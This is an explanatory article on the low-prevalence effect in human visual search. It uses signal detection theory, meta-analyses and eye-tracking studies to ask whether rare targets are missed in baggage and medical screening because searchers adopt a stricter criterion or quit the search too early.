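# The Low-Prevalence Effect: Why Rare Targets Are Missed in Screening and Review

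## What the low-prevalence effect is and how it is measured

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency of people searching for something to miss a larger share of it when it is rare than when it is common, even if nothing else about the task changes. Psychologists call the thing being searched for the target, and the share of cases that contain a target the prevalence. A case can be a suitcase in an X-ray machine, a mammogram, a slide of cells or, in the laboratory, a single picture on a screen, which experimenters call a trial. Many important searches have very low prevalence. For example, nearly all suitcases are harmless, and nearly all women who attend breast screening are free of cancer.

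The standard demonstration is *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, a two-page report that Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published in *Nature* in 2005. Their volunteers had no training as screeners. On each trial, a volunteer looked at a picture of overlapping objects and pressed one key if it contained a tool and another if it did not. The objects overlapped because the team wanted some of the clutter and ambiguity of a medical X-ray or a packed bag, as Wolfe (2016) explained in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The picture stayed on the screen until the volunteer answered, and the computer then showed whether the answer was right.

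The experimenters varied how often a tool appeared. When half of the pictures contained one, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. At 10% prevalence they missed 16%, and at 1% they missed 30%.

These percentages are shares of the tools present, not counts of missed tools. A thousand pictures at 50% prevalence contain 500 tools, of which a volunteer with a 7% miss rate overlooks 35. At 10% prevalence the volunteer overlooks 16 of 100 tools, and at 1%, three of ten. The number of missed tools falls from 35 to 3 while the share missed more than quadruples, so a manager who counted errors would see an improvement. The low-prevalence effect concerns the share, which is what matters to a patient with a tumour because it is the chance that the person reading her scan will overlook it.

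Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner based their first explanation on response times. A searcher who finds a tool can stop at once, while one who has found nothing has to decide when to give up, so "no" ordinarily takes longer than "yes". At 1% prevalence, the volunteers gave up in less time than they needed, on average, to find a tool that was present. The researchers suggested that searchers adjust from trial to trial, stopping slightly earlier after each correct "no" and taking more care after each mistake. Under this account, when half of the pictures contain a tool, a hasty searcher soon misses one and slows down. When only one picture in a hundred does, the searcher gives many correct "no" answers in a row and is stopping too early to find the next tool by the time it appears. Later writers call the stopping point the quitting threshold.

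Two years later, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff repeated the search for tools in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). This time the objects did not overlap, the rarest condition had tools on 2% of trials, and nobody told the volunteers whether they were right. Volunteers who could not correct their answers missed 10%, 19% and 31% of tools at prevalences of 50%, 10% and 2%, nearly the same as in the earlier study. In the 2% condition, they answered an average of 231 milliseconds faster on the trials leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a hit. This fits the idea that searchers speed up until they miss a target, but it is only a correlation. A volunteer whose mind had wandered might both answer faster and look less carefully.

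### Four outcomes and two rates

A search with a yes-or-no answer can end in four ways. If a target is present, "yes" is a hit and "no" is a miss. If no target is present, "yes" is a false alarm and "no" is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of cases with a target in which the searcher says "yes", and the miss rate is the share of those cases in which the searcher says "no". The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a target in which the searcher says "yes".

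Each rate is calculated from only one kind of case, so prevalence does not enter into the calculation. A metal detector with a fixed setting would miss the same share of knives whether knives were common or rare. If a person's miss rate rises when targets become rare, the person has started to search or answer differently. Overall accuracy is a much poorer guide because, at 1% prevalence, a volunteer who answered "no" on every trial would be right 99% of the time but miss every target.

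Wolfe reports that false alarms in the 2005 experiment also became less frequent as tools became rarer. People who had grown more reluctant to say "yes" would be expected to miss more tools and raise fewer false alarms. To find out whether reluctance explains the whole change, a researcher needs to separate it from any loss of ability to tell a tool from a toy.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory is a standard mathematical treatment of yes-or-no decisions. It assumes that every case gives the searcher some amount of evidence that a target is present. This evidence is noisy. On an X-ray, a hairdryer can look rather like a gun, and a gun lying end-on can be hard to recognize. Over many cases, the amount of evidence forms two bell curves of the same width, one around a low average for cases without a target and one around a higher average for cases with a target. The curves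 overlap, so no decision rule can avoid all mistakes. The searcher settles on a cut-off and says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two curves, counted in standard deviations (the usual measure of a bell curve's width). A larger d′ means that the searcher's evidence separates targets from everything else more cleanly. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off, measured from the point halfway between the two averages. A searcher with c at 0 leans neither way. A positive c means that the searcher demands more evidence before saying "yes", and researchers call such a criterion conservative. Both quantities follow from the two rates:

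d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a bell curve that has that proportion of the curve below it. The curve has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of it lies below the average, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the average, so z(84%) is about 1. The curve is symmetrical, so z(16%) is about −1, and z(2.3%) is about −2.

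Suppose a baggage screener has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. Then d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2, and c = −½ × (1 − 1) = 0. Now suppose the screener's eyesight, training and equipment stay the same, so d′ remains at 2, but the screener becomes more reluctant to stop the belt. The rates change as follows.

| Criterion (c), with d′ fixed at 2 | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
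| 0 | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 7% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 2% |

The screeners in the top and bottom rows can tell weapons from hairdryers equally well, but the one in the bottom row misses three times as many weapons while raising almost no false alarms. A rise in misses therefore doesn't prove that screeners have become worse at telling the two apart, and researchers need the false-alarm rate to interpret it.

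In Fleck and Mitroff's study, volunteers who could not take back an answer had average false-alarm rates of 0.70%, 0.22% and 0.06% at the three levels of prevalence. Applying the same formulas to these rates and the volunteers' miss rates gives the following values.

| Prevalence | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
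| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Sensitivity (d′) barely changes, while the criterion (c) more than doubles. The data are too imprecise to support such a close match. The rates are averages over ten people, and the false-alarm rate in the bottom row comes from about six wrong answers in 9,800 trials, so a few more errors would have shifted both d′ and c. Still, the direction of the result agrees with earlier research. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a consistent finding that prevalence mainly affects the criterion.

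A change in c describes a change in the searcher's answers, which can have different causes. The formulas use only the key the searcher pressed, so a miss counts the same whether the volunteer examined a wrench and judged it too doubtful to report, stopped before reaching it, or saw it and pressed "no" out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff attributed many of their volunteers' misses to hasty key presses of this last kind. The calculation also assumes that the two bell curves have the same width. If targets vary more than harmless objects do, a change in the cut-off alone can look partly like a change in d′.

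Rare targets also make miss rates harder to measure precisely. At 2% prevalence, a volunteer must complete 1,000 trials to see twenty targets, and each additional miss changes that person's miss rate by five percentage points. Very low false-alarm rates cause a different problem. Another group of Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers made no false alarms at 10% prevalence, and because z has no finite value for a rate of zero, a researcher must adjust the rate before using the formulas.

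As Wolfe points out, "sensitivity" usually means d′ in psychology, but in medicine it means the hit rate. Doctors call the correct rejection rate "specificity". In the screener example above, a doctor would say that sensitivity fell from 84% to 50%, while a psychologist would say that it stayed at 2. Here, "sensitivity" always means d′.

### Radiology, baggage screening and real prevalence

Radiologists studied the effects of low prevalence before psychologists did. Caruso and colleagues trace this work to the radiologist Harold Kundel, who argued that low prevalence could bias the decisions of people reading medical images and make their measured sensitivity and specificity hard to interpret. Researchers who want to know how well doctors read X-rays usually show them a set in which disease is common, because a set with realistic prevalence would take too long to read. If doctors answer differently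 when disease is rare, the rates from such a test will not apply in the clinic. Later experiments with radiologists gave mixed results. Psychologists studied the effects separately, with airport baggage screening in mind, and tried to isolate the mechanisms in volunteers.

Vigilance experiments before the 2005 study had suggested that observers detect rare signals less often. In those experiments, people watched for long periods for brief, infrequent signals, and could not go back to one they had missed. Wolfe stresses that a screener works with a complicated image that stays in view until the screener chooses to move on. The volunteers in the 2005 study could likewise have looked for as long as they liked.

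Prevalence in real screening is lower than in almost any laboratory experiment. Wolfe reports that radiologists in North America can expect three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened, a prevalence of 0.3% to 0.4%. Caruso and colleagues put the prevalence in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%. Laboratory searches usually have a target on half of the trials, and in their statistical summary of experiments on the effect, Caruso and colleagues counted any prevalence from 1% to 30% as low. Even the lowest prevalence in the 2005 experiment, 1%, was about three times that in mammography screening, so applying the laboratory results to screening means extrapolating to lower prevalences. Misses in that experiment nearly doubled when prevalence fell from 10% to 1%, which makes it plausible that they remain high below 1%, but the experiment did not test prevalences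 that low.

Prevalence alone does not determine the size of the effect. The 2005 volunteers missed 16% of tools at 10% prevalence. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) note that untrained observers in other experiments have missed 40% or more at 10% prevalence or below. The pace of the work also varies widely. Fleck and Mitroff report that their volunteers took less than three seconds per picture on average, while airport screeners spend about three to five seconds on a bag, and radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day. A habit of saying "no" too quickly therefore seems more likely to form among airport screeners than among radiologists.

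A high miss rate in the field can have causes other than rarity. Wolfe cites estimates that screening misses 20% to 30% of breast cancers, and Peltier and Becker cite a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, but some tumours are faint and smugglers try to hide weapons. To attribute misses to prevalence, a researcher has to compare how often the same kind of searcher misses the same kind of target when it is rare and when it is common.

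That comparison is difficult to make in a clinic. If a radiologist misses a cancer, the patient goes home and the researcher may never learn of it. The correct answer can also be in dispute. Wolfe remarks that it is surprisingly hard to get a group of radiologists to agree that a normal chest X-ray shows nothing suspicious. Some medical searches also do not end in a single yes or no. A slide from a cervical smear can hold many thousands of cells, and a cytologist (a specialist in reading cells) may correctly mark one abnormal cell, overlook a second and mark a healthy third, so that one slide yields a hit, a miss and a false alarm. Statisticians have developed separate methods for such tasks that plot the number of false alarms instead of the proportion. The plain formulas for d′ and c suit searches with one answer per case, as in most of the laboratory work.

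A searcher can miss a rare target at several points between the first glance and the key press. The eyes may never land near it, or they may land near it without attention picking it out, because they rest on one spot for only about a quarter of a second, too short a time to identify everything in view (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022, *Normal blindness*). Guidance, the steering of attention towards items that share features with the target, may lead the searcher away from a target that looks unlike the expected one. Attention may select the target but move on before enough evidence has accumulated. The searcher may study the target and still judge it harmless, which becomes more likely as the criterion grows more conservative. The searcher may also reach the quitting threshold and end the search before finding the target, or recognise it too late to avoid pressing "no". Kundel and two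 colleagues used eye tracking to sort radiologists' misses into three groups: the eyes never settled on the target, settled on it for less than about half a second, or examined it at length without the radiologist reporting it. Researchers have traditionally taken the three groups to be about equally common in images of bone, breast and lung, but those proportions are for missed findings in general and do not separate rare targets from common ones.

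## A stricter standard for saying "target", or a weaker ability to see it

People who miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare may be demanding more evidence before they answer "target", or they may have become worse at telling targets from everything else. In signal detection theory, the first is a rise in the criterion (c) and the second is a fall in sensitivity (d′). Screeners whose criterion has risen could find more targets by accepting weaker evidence, but they would also raise more false alarms. If sensitivity has fallen, screeners need better evidence, for instance from clearer images or a more thorough search.

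False alarms help to separate the two explanations. As *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on prolonged watching tasks, sets out, a stricter criterion lowers both hits and false alarms, while a loss of sensitivity lowers hits and raises false alarms, because the searcher confuses targets with harmless objects more often in both directions. The baggage screener from the earlier example, who starts with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0, could come to miss 31% of weapons in any of these ways:

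| Change in the screener | d′ | c | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| Stricter criterion only | 2 | 0.5 | 31% | 7% |
| Lower sensitivity only | 1 | 0 | 31% | 31% |
| Some of each | 1.5 | 0.25 | 31% | 16% |

A fall in false alarms is good evidence that the criterion has become stricter, but sensitivity may have dropped as well. Researchers have to calculate d′ to find out.

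### Simulated baggage searches

Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues made this calculation in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). Their volunteers searched simulated X-ray images of baggage, with feedback after each trial, and prevalence fell from 50% to 2%. Hit and false-alarm rates were both lower when targets were rare, as expected with a stricter criterion. Sensitivity (d′) was, if anything, slightly higher at low prevalence, and the team concluded that the criterion had shifted.

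Wolfe and Michael Van Wert followed this up with two experiments. The security writer Schneier reprinted their summary in *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010). In one experiment, targets appeared on 98% of trials, and volunteers made more false alarms, as expected if higher prevalence makes people readier to say "target". In the other, prevalence rose and fell smoothly over 1,000 trials. The volunteers' criterion followed it, becoming stricter whenever targets grew rarer, while d′ did not vary with prevalence. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two fixed conditions, because tiredness or practice would be unlikely to make the criterion keep reversing in step with prevalence.

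### What the pooled experiments show

The largest meta-analysis on this subject, by Caruso and colleagues in 2026, combined 62 comparisons of search at low prevalence (1% to 30%) and medium prevalence (40% to 60%), drawn from 29 publications. They included only published searches from which they could obtain both d′ and c. The tasks ranged from finding a letter T among Ls to reading medical images.

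To put such different tasks on one scale, they converted each comparison to Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. They subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium-prevalence one, so a negative g for the criterion means people were stricter when targets were rare.

| Measure | Average g | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
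|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion (c) | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

The confidence interval shows the uncertainty about the average, and the prediction interval shows where a new study's result is expected to fall. For the criterion, even the prediction interval is entirely below zero, so a new study should find people stricter at low prevalence, though perhaps only slightly. The average difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant (p = 0.265), and a new study could easily find a difference in either direction.

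The effect on sensitivity could still be real even though it was not significant. A positive g means that people discriminated better when targets were more common, and the confidence interval allows a loss of up to 0.37 at low prevalence. That would be only about a fifth of the criterion effect. Neither effect size measures how many targets were missed, because each is scaled by how much people differed from one another on that measure.

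Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift in studies with trial-level feedback, where volunteers learned after every case whether they were right. The shift was 0.97 larger than in studies without feedback, probably because volunteers kept seeing that targets were scarce, but the confidence interval is wide, from 0.08 to 1.86. The shift also grew by 0.054 for each percentage point of difference between the two prevalences. These differences ranged from 25 to 48 points, so the model predicts a shift about 1.2 larger at the widest gap than at the narrowest. Feedback given only at the end of a block of trials made no detectable difference, but all six estimates came from a single publication.

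These were the only two significant results among 24 regressions, and about one would be expected by chance at the usual 5% level. Studies with and without feedback may also differ in other ways. Still, Caruso and colleagues had predicted both results. Experiments that withheld feedback from some volunteers, in searches for road hazards and for cancerous blood cells, also found that the shift shrank or disappeared without it. The wave experiment is consistent with the result on prevalence.

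Todd Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the 2005 experiment, published a meta-analysis in 2017, *Prevalence in visual search*. It covered 37 effects from 13 publications, and Horowitz also found that prevalence changed the criterion and not sensitivity. Seven of the 13 publications, including the 2007 baggage study, also appear in the 2026 analysis, so the two analyses do not confirm the result independently. But 22 of the 29 publications in the 2026 analysis were not in Horowitz's, and the main result stayed the same with them included.

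The two analyses differ on whether the type of image affects how far the criterion shifts. Horowitz found smaller shifts with simulated baggage and larger ones with simple shapes, while Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between types. Effects from the same publication tend to be similar, which can make a pattern look more certain than it is, and Caruso and colleagues note that Horowitz did not describe any correction for this. But their own comparison involving shapes had too little data to be reliable, so it cannot show that Horowitz was wrong about shapes. Neither analysis found a reliable difference between professional searchers and novices in how far their criterion shifted.

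### Missing results and small studies

Caruso and colleagues identified roughly 140 effects that met their criteria but could analyse fewer than half of them, because the rest lacked enough data. The missing effects would distort the averages only if they differed from the analysed ones, and nobody can check that without the data. The analysis also left out unpublished work.

Small studies tended to report larger criterion shifts than large ones, and a test for this pattern was significant (p = 0.013). One possible reason is publication bias, since small studies may be more likely to be published when they find a large effect. Caruso and colleagues think it more likely that the tasks differed in how much they shift the criterion. They also doubt that unpublished results could overturn an effect this large. They seem right about the direction of the effect, but its size is less certain. If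 publication bias played any part, the estimate of 1.80 is too high. Many of the experiments also gave feedback after each trial, which screeners and radiologists seldom get. For sensitivity, the same test showed no sign of a difference between small and large studies.

None of this addresses the more basic question of whether d′ and c measure what they are supposed to when targets are rare.

### When false alarms are close to zero

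The test that separates the two explanations works only if false alarms can fall. In many search tasks they are already so rare that they can hardly fall further. *Beyond detection rate* calls this a floor effect and warns that it makes a stricter criterion indistinguishable from a loss of sensitivity.

Suppose a volunteer searches 100 pictures at 50% prevalence and 500 pictures at 2%. She misses 5 of the 50 targets in the first set (10%) and 3 of the 10 in the second (30%), and she never raises a false alarm. To calculate d′, the researcher has to adjust the false-alarm rate of zero. A common rule, which Caruso and colleagues also used, replaces zero with 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials without a target. That gives 1/100, or 1%, for the first set and 1/980, or about 0.1%, for the second. The calculation is then:

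50% prevalence: d′ = z(90%) − z(1%) = 1.28 + 2.33 = 3.6

2% prevalence: d′ = z(70%) − z(0.1%) = 0.52 + 3.08 = 3.6

Sensitivity seems not to have changed at all, while c rises from 0.5 to 1.3. It looks like a pure criterion shift. But the apparent fall in false alarms comes entirely from the number of pictures. The volunteer made none in either set, and her true rates could be either of these:

| True false-alarm rate at 50% prevalence | True false-alarm rate at 2% prevalence | d′ at 50% | d′ at 2% |
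|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.4 | 3.6 |

In the upper row, the volunteer has become stricter but can see targets as well as before. In the lower row, her sensitivity has dropped by 0.8. Both rows fit her results well, because at these rates a volunteer would quite often complete both sets without a false alarm. A rise in c doesn't distinguish them either, because c also rises in the lower row, from 0.9 to 1.3. When targets give weaker evidence, the midpoint from which c is measured moves down, so c rises even though the volunteer demands as much evidence as before.

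The imaginary numbers of trials come from a real experiment. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, had 100 students look for a tool among everyday objects, with six objects in each picture, and analysed the results of 97. Each student did the task once on camera and once unobserved. Unobserved, they produced these averages:

| Prevalence | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
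|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 2.73% | 3.63 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 19.0% | 0.37% | 3.40 | 0.76 |
| 2% | 33.4% | 0.13% | 3.45 | 1.24 |

The false-alarm rate fell about twentyfold between the top and bottom rows. With nearly a hundred students, that fall is far too large for a correction rule to have produced, so the criterion did become stricter. The drop in d′ was small but statistically significant, which seems to contradict the 2007 baggage study. According to the formulas, though, the drop in d′ shown in the table would by itself add only about one percentage point to the miss rate, compared with about 23 points for the change in c alone.

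The drop in d′ is also doubtful. Miyazaki calculated d′ for each student, adjusting any perfect scores, and then averaged the results. Applying the formula once to the group's average rates instead gives a d′ of about 3.45 at both 50% and 2% prevalence. Because the drop depends on the order of averaging, it is weak evidence of a real change. The same caution applies to studies that found d′ unchanged, particularly small ones in which most volunteers made no false alarms.

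Researchers who study prolonged watching have argued about this for years. David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek contended in 2016 that the usual sensitivity measures are not free of bias when false alarms are extremely rare. In *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, Fraulini (2017) objected that their analyses did not capture how changes in bias and sensitivity can appear in signal detection theory. In practice, visual search researchers can address the problem by making the task hard enough, or the experiment large enough, to produce false alarms they can count.

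### When targets vary more than harmless objects

d′ and c are based on the assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide, which is probably wrong in baggage screening. A pistol seen from the side is much easier to spot than a dismantled one, so the strength of the evidence probably varies more among bags with targets than among ordinary bags.

Researchers can check by plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) for the same people at several criteria. If ability stays constant and the curves are equally wide, the points lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. If the target curve is wider, the slope is less than 1. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) reports that the averaged results of the 2007 baggage experiments seem to lie on a line with a slope of about 0.6, and that other baggage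 studies that varied prevalence gave similar figures. A slope of 0.6 means the target curve is about 1.7 times as wide as the other.

When the widths are unequal, a constant d′ can hide a loss of ability. Take the screener with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and suppose a stricter criterion cuts false alarms to 2.3%. With equal widths, hits drop to 50% and d′ stays at 2. With a slope of 0.6, hits drop only to about 66%, because more targets give evidence strong enough to meet the stricter criterion. The usual formula then gives a d′ of 2.4, although the screener is no better at the task. If d′ had instead stayed at 2, the screener would have lost some ability.

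Sterchi and colleagues showed the distortion directly in 31 professional screeners. For half of the test, they told the screeners to decide as they would at work. For the other half, they told them to clear a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Half of the bags contained a prohibited item under both instructions, so prevalence played no part. The analysis covered the 21 screeners who actually said "target" more often when asked to be cautious. For items they knew from training, their hits rose from 79% to 90% and their false alarms from 9% to 25%, and d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01. For unfamiliar items it fell from 1.63 to 1.27. The screeners had taken longer over the bags, so a real loss of ability would be odd. Sterchi and colleagues therefore used a measure that allows for unequal widths:

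dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the slope, and the formula reduces to d′ when s is 1. With s set to 0.6, sensitivity did not change significantly for either kind of item.

It would be circular to estimate the slope from a prevalence experiment by assuming that ability stayed constant, and then use that slope to show that it did. Sterchi and colleagues avoided this by having a second group of 124 screeners judge bags at a constant 50% prevalence and rate their confidence in each answer. They treated each confidence level as a possible cut-off, which let them trace the line without changing prevalence. The average slope was 0.54, close to the 0.56 from Wolfe and Van Wert's experiments, in which prevalence did change. Rarer targets therefore seem to move baggage searchers along much the same line as requiring more confidence before saying "target" does,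 as we would expect from a criterion shift.

That argument works for baggage, where several teams have measured the slope, but it may not hold for other searches. If a slope of 0.6 applied to Miyazaki's pictures of tools, dₐ calculated from the students' average rates would fall from about 3.3 at 50% prevalence to 2.7 at 2%. The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues pooled d′ values from many kinds of task, so its finding of no average change could also hide a modest loss in tasks where the target curve is the wider one. Baggage studies don't all agree either. Sterchi and colleagues mention a 2013 experiment with newly trained airport screeners in which d′ was lower when targets were rare, the reverse of what a slope of 0.6 predicts. They advise researchers to calculate sensitivity with slopes of both 0.5 and 1 and check whether the conclusion holds for each.

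### One search contains many judgements

Even with the right slope, the calculation treats a whole picture as one piece of evidence and the search as one decision. This is reasonable if a picture flashes and the viewer answers after a single glance. Clarke, Nowakowska and Hunt (2019) note in *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* that theories based on signal detection have mostly dealt with searches of that kind. But when people can move their eyes around a picture, they make a series of decisions about where to look next and how long to keep searching, and each depends on the ones before.

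In a talk that the Association for Psychological Science reported in *Visual Search Gets Real*, Wolfe described search as two repeated decisions. The searcher decides whether the object they are attending to is the target. If it isn't, they decide whether to quit or move on to another object. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that prevalence affects both decisions by changing the quitting threshold and how much evidence a searcher requires before calling an object a target.

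A change in the quitting threshold alone can look like a stricter criterion. For example, a screener might search bags of 20 objects, recognising a weapon 90% of the time when they examine it and mistaking any given harmless object for a weapon 1% of the time. If the screener checks all 20 objects, they raise a false alarm on 18% of harmless bags and stop about 92% of the bags that hold a weapon. If they check only ten objects, chosen at random, and judge each as before, false alarms fall to 10% because there are fewer chances to make one, and hits fall to 50% because half of the weapons go unexamined. The criterion c, calculated for whole bags, rises from −0.2 to 0.7, although the screener's standard for calling an object a weapon has not changed.

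In this example d′ also falls, from 2.3 to 1.3. Since experiments find little or no fall in d′ on average, stopping a random search early is unlikely to explain the whole low-prevalence effect. Stopping early could still explain part of it, especially if searchers look at the most suspicious objects first and so miss fewer targets when they stop. Wolfe's *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022) describes the effect as "largely, but not entirely" a criterion shift, and adds that people tend to abandon an unsuccessful search sooner when targets are rare. In the experiment with the wave of changing prevalence, both the volunteers' criterion and the time they took to answer "no target" changed with prevalence.

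## Ending the search too early and overlooking the target

A baggage screener can miss a gun by stopping the search before looking at it, or by looking at it and mistaking it for something harmless. To tell these two kinds of miss apart, researchers have recorded where people look and designed tasks that don't let them stop early.

### The multiple-decision model

Most of this work tests the multiple-decision model, which Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (2010). It builds on an older account of how attention moves around a picture. Taken together, the two describe a search as follows:

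1. A quick analysis of the whole picture gives each object a level of activation, which is higher for objects that stand out or resemble the target. Attention goes to the object with the highest activation.
2. Evidence about that object builds up until the searcher decides whether it is the target. If the decision is yes, the searcher answers "target" and the search ends.
3. If the decision is no, the searcher either gives up or goes on. An internal signal grows for as long as the search remains unsuccessful. Until it reaches the quitting threshold, attention keeps moving to the next object, and the searcher judges that one in the same way.
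4. Once the signal reaches the threshold, the searcher answers "no target".

In this model, rarity makes the searcher both stricter about each object and quicker to give up.

Peltier and Becker (2016) used a drift-diffusion model to describe how a searcher judges a single object. The model treats a decision as a noisy walk between two boundaries. If the boundaries are 0 for "harmless" and 10 for "target", evidence moves the searcher up or down the scale until they reach one of them and decide. An unbiased searcher starts at 5, but one who expects no target starts lower, and so needs less evidence to dismiss an object and more to accept it as a target.

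Suppose the scale has length a, the walk starts at z, and evidence from a target pushes it upwards at an average rate v, with random variation of variance 1 per unit of time. The chance that the searcher wrongly dismisses a target is then:

P(dismissed) = (e^(−2vz) − e^(−2va)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

With a at 10 and v at 0.4, a searcher who starts at 5 dismisses 1.8% of the targets they inspect, and one who starts at 3 dismisses 9%. If harmless objects push the walk downwards just as strongly, lowering the start from 5 to 3 also cuts the chance of mistaking one for a target from 1.8% to 0.3%. The numbers are invented, but they show how an expectation can produce more misses and fewer false alarms even when the quality of the evidence stays the same.

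In 1996, Chun and Wolfe proposed a mechanism for how searchers adjust their quitting threshold from trial to trial. As Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022) describe it in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, an object must reach a minimum level of activation, the activation threshold, to get a closer look. The searcher raises the activation threshold after each correct "no", so fewer objects qualify, and lowers it after a miss. A high activation threshold therefore goes with a low quitting threshold. Response times show the saw-tooth pattern this mechanism would produce, with "no" answers speeding up gradually after each success and slowing sharply after a miss.

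The mechanism works only if searchers find out about their misses, and outside the laboratory they seldom do. Becker and colleagues suspected that people also decide when to stop based on how long targets usually take to find. They asked 38 students to search 24 small Cs for one with a gap at the top, and gave them no feedback. The computer tracked the students' eyes and inserted a target near the point of gaze during an eye movement, about two seconds into the search in one block of trials and four seconds in the other. In the four-second block, the students took 1.85 seconds longer on average to find targets and searched 0.65 seconds longer before giving up on pictures without one (p = 0.04). Searchers can evidently adjust when they stop without hearing about misses, although their stopping times increased only about a third as much as their finding times. In both blocks, half of the trials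 contained a target, so the experiment does not show how much prevalence would change stopping times.

### Why hurrying does not explain the misses

A simpler explanation would be a trade-off between speed and accuracy. People who give the same answer hundreds of times get faster, and fast answers are more often wrong. At low prevalence the repeated answer is "no", so misses might rise just because people hurry. The experiment at 98% prevalence tested this by making "yes" the repeated answer. If repetition leads to haste, the volunteers, who made extra false alarms, should also have answered "yes" faster.

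But the "yes" answers were no faster and the rare "no" answers became much slower, so haste cannot explain the additional errors. The slow "no" answers fit a higher quitting threshold, because a screener who is almost sure that a bag holds a weapon will keep looking after finding nothing on the first pass.

In the experiment in which prevalence rose and fell, volunteers said "no" faster when targets were rarer, but the time they took to say "yes" did not change with prevalence. If they had been hurrying in general when targets were rare, they would have said "yes" faster too.

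Wolfe and Van Wert argued that searchers use two separate criteria, one for judging each object and one for deciding when to quit. They concluded that a change in one overall criterion was also not enough to explain the results. A searcher who simply leaned towards "yes" might be expected to say "yes" sooner and "no" later, but only the timing of the "no" answers changed.

The steady "yes" times do not quite fit their own model, since someone who demands more evidence should take longer to accept a target. Early quitting may hide the delay, because the searches that would have taken longest to find the target end as misses and are left out of the average. Other experiments have found a delay. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), volunteers took 2.86 seconds to find a target at 10% prevalence and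 2.67 seconds at 40%.

Fast "no" answers may have causes other than a lower quitting threshold. *Salient distractors influence information accrual rather than quitting threshold in visual search* reports two experiments in which a conspicuous but irrelevant object led people to say "no" sooner and miss more targets. When that object shared features with the target, people said "no" more slowly. The paper proposes that evidence from the whole display accumulates towards "target" or "no target", and that the conspicuous object changes how fast it accumulates. These experiments concern conspicuous objects, not prevalence, but they are a reason to look for more direct evidence than response times.

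### Targets never looked at and targets passed over

Eye tracking provides some of that evidence. Researchers call a miss a search error or selection error if the searcher's eyes never landed on the target, and an identification error if they did. A lower quitting threshold should produce more search errors, and a stricter standard for calling an object a target should produce more identification errors.

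Peltier and Becker found that volunteers both ended the search too early and overlooked targets when targets appeared on 10% of trials. According to Becker and colleagues' account of the study, search errors made up 76% of the misses and identification errors 24%. When targets were rare, volunteers looked at fewer objects before reporting that no target was present, and they detected a target about half as often at 10% prevalence as at 50%.

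The smaller share of misses, in which volunteers looked at the target but did not report it, can still represent a serious failure to recognise targets. Suppose volunteers miss 60 of 100 rare targets. On those proportions, they never looked at about 46 targets, and they failed to report about 14 of the 54 they did look at, or roughly a quarter. A screener who checked every object in every bag, but judged each one as these volunteers did, would still miss many weapons.

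The 76% is also a share of all misses at low prevalence, not just the extra misses caused by rarity. People fail to look at some targets even when targets are common. If search errors made up nearly all misses at 50% prevalence, identification errors would account for more than 24% of the extra misses. We need the counts of each kind of error at both prevalences to work out how much each contributes to the low-prevalence effect.

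Differences between people also suggest that giving up early matters. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 students looked for a T among 24 similar shapes. Their average score, calculated as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, was 0.56 at 50% prevalence and 0.40 at 10%. At 10%, students' scores correlated at 0.79 with how long they took to say "no" when there was no target, so search time accounted for about 62% of the variation in scores. Those who searched for longer might also have been more motivated or had better working memory, which also predicted performance. More time alone is not enough, since forcing people to answer more slowly did not help them find rare targets in an earlier experiment.

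Sorting misses by where the eyes landed can misclassify some of them. Godwin, Hout and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments*, point out that people can process several objects at once. A searcher might therefore notice a target and dismiss it without looking directly at it. Researchers would then count the miss as a search error, even though the searcher had in effect judged the target. Some of the 76% may be misses of this kind.

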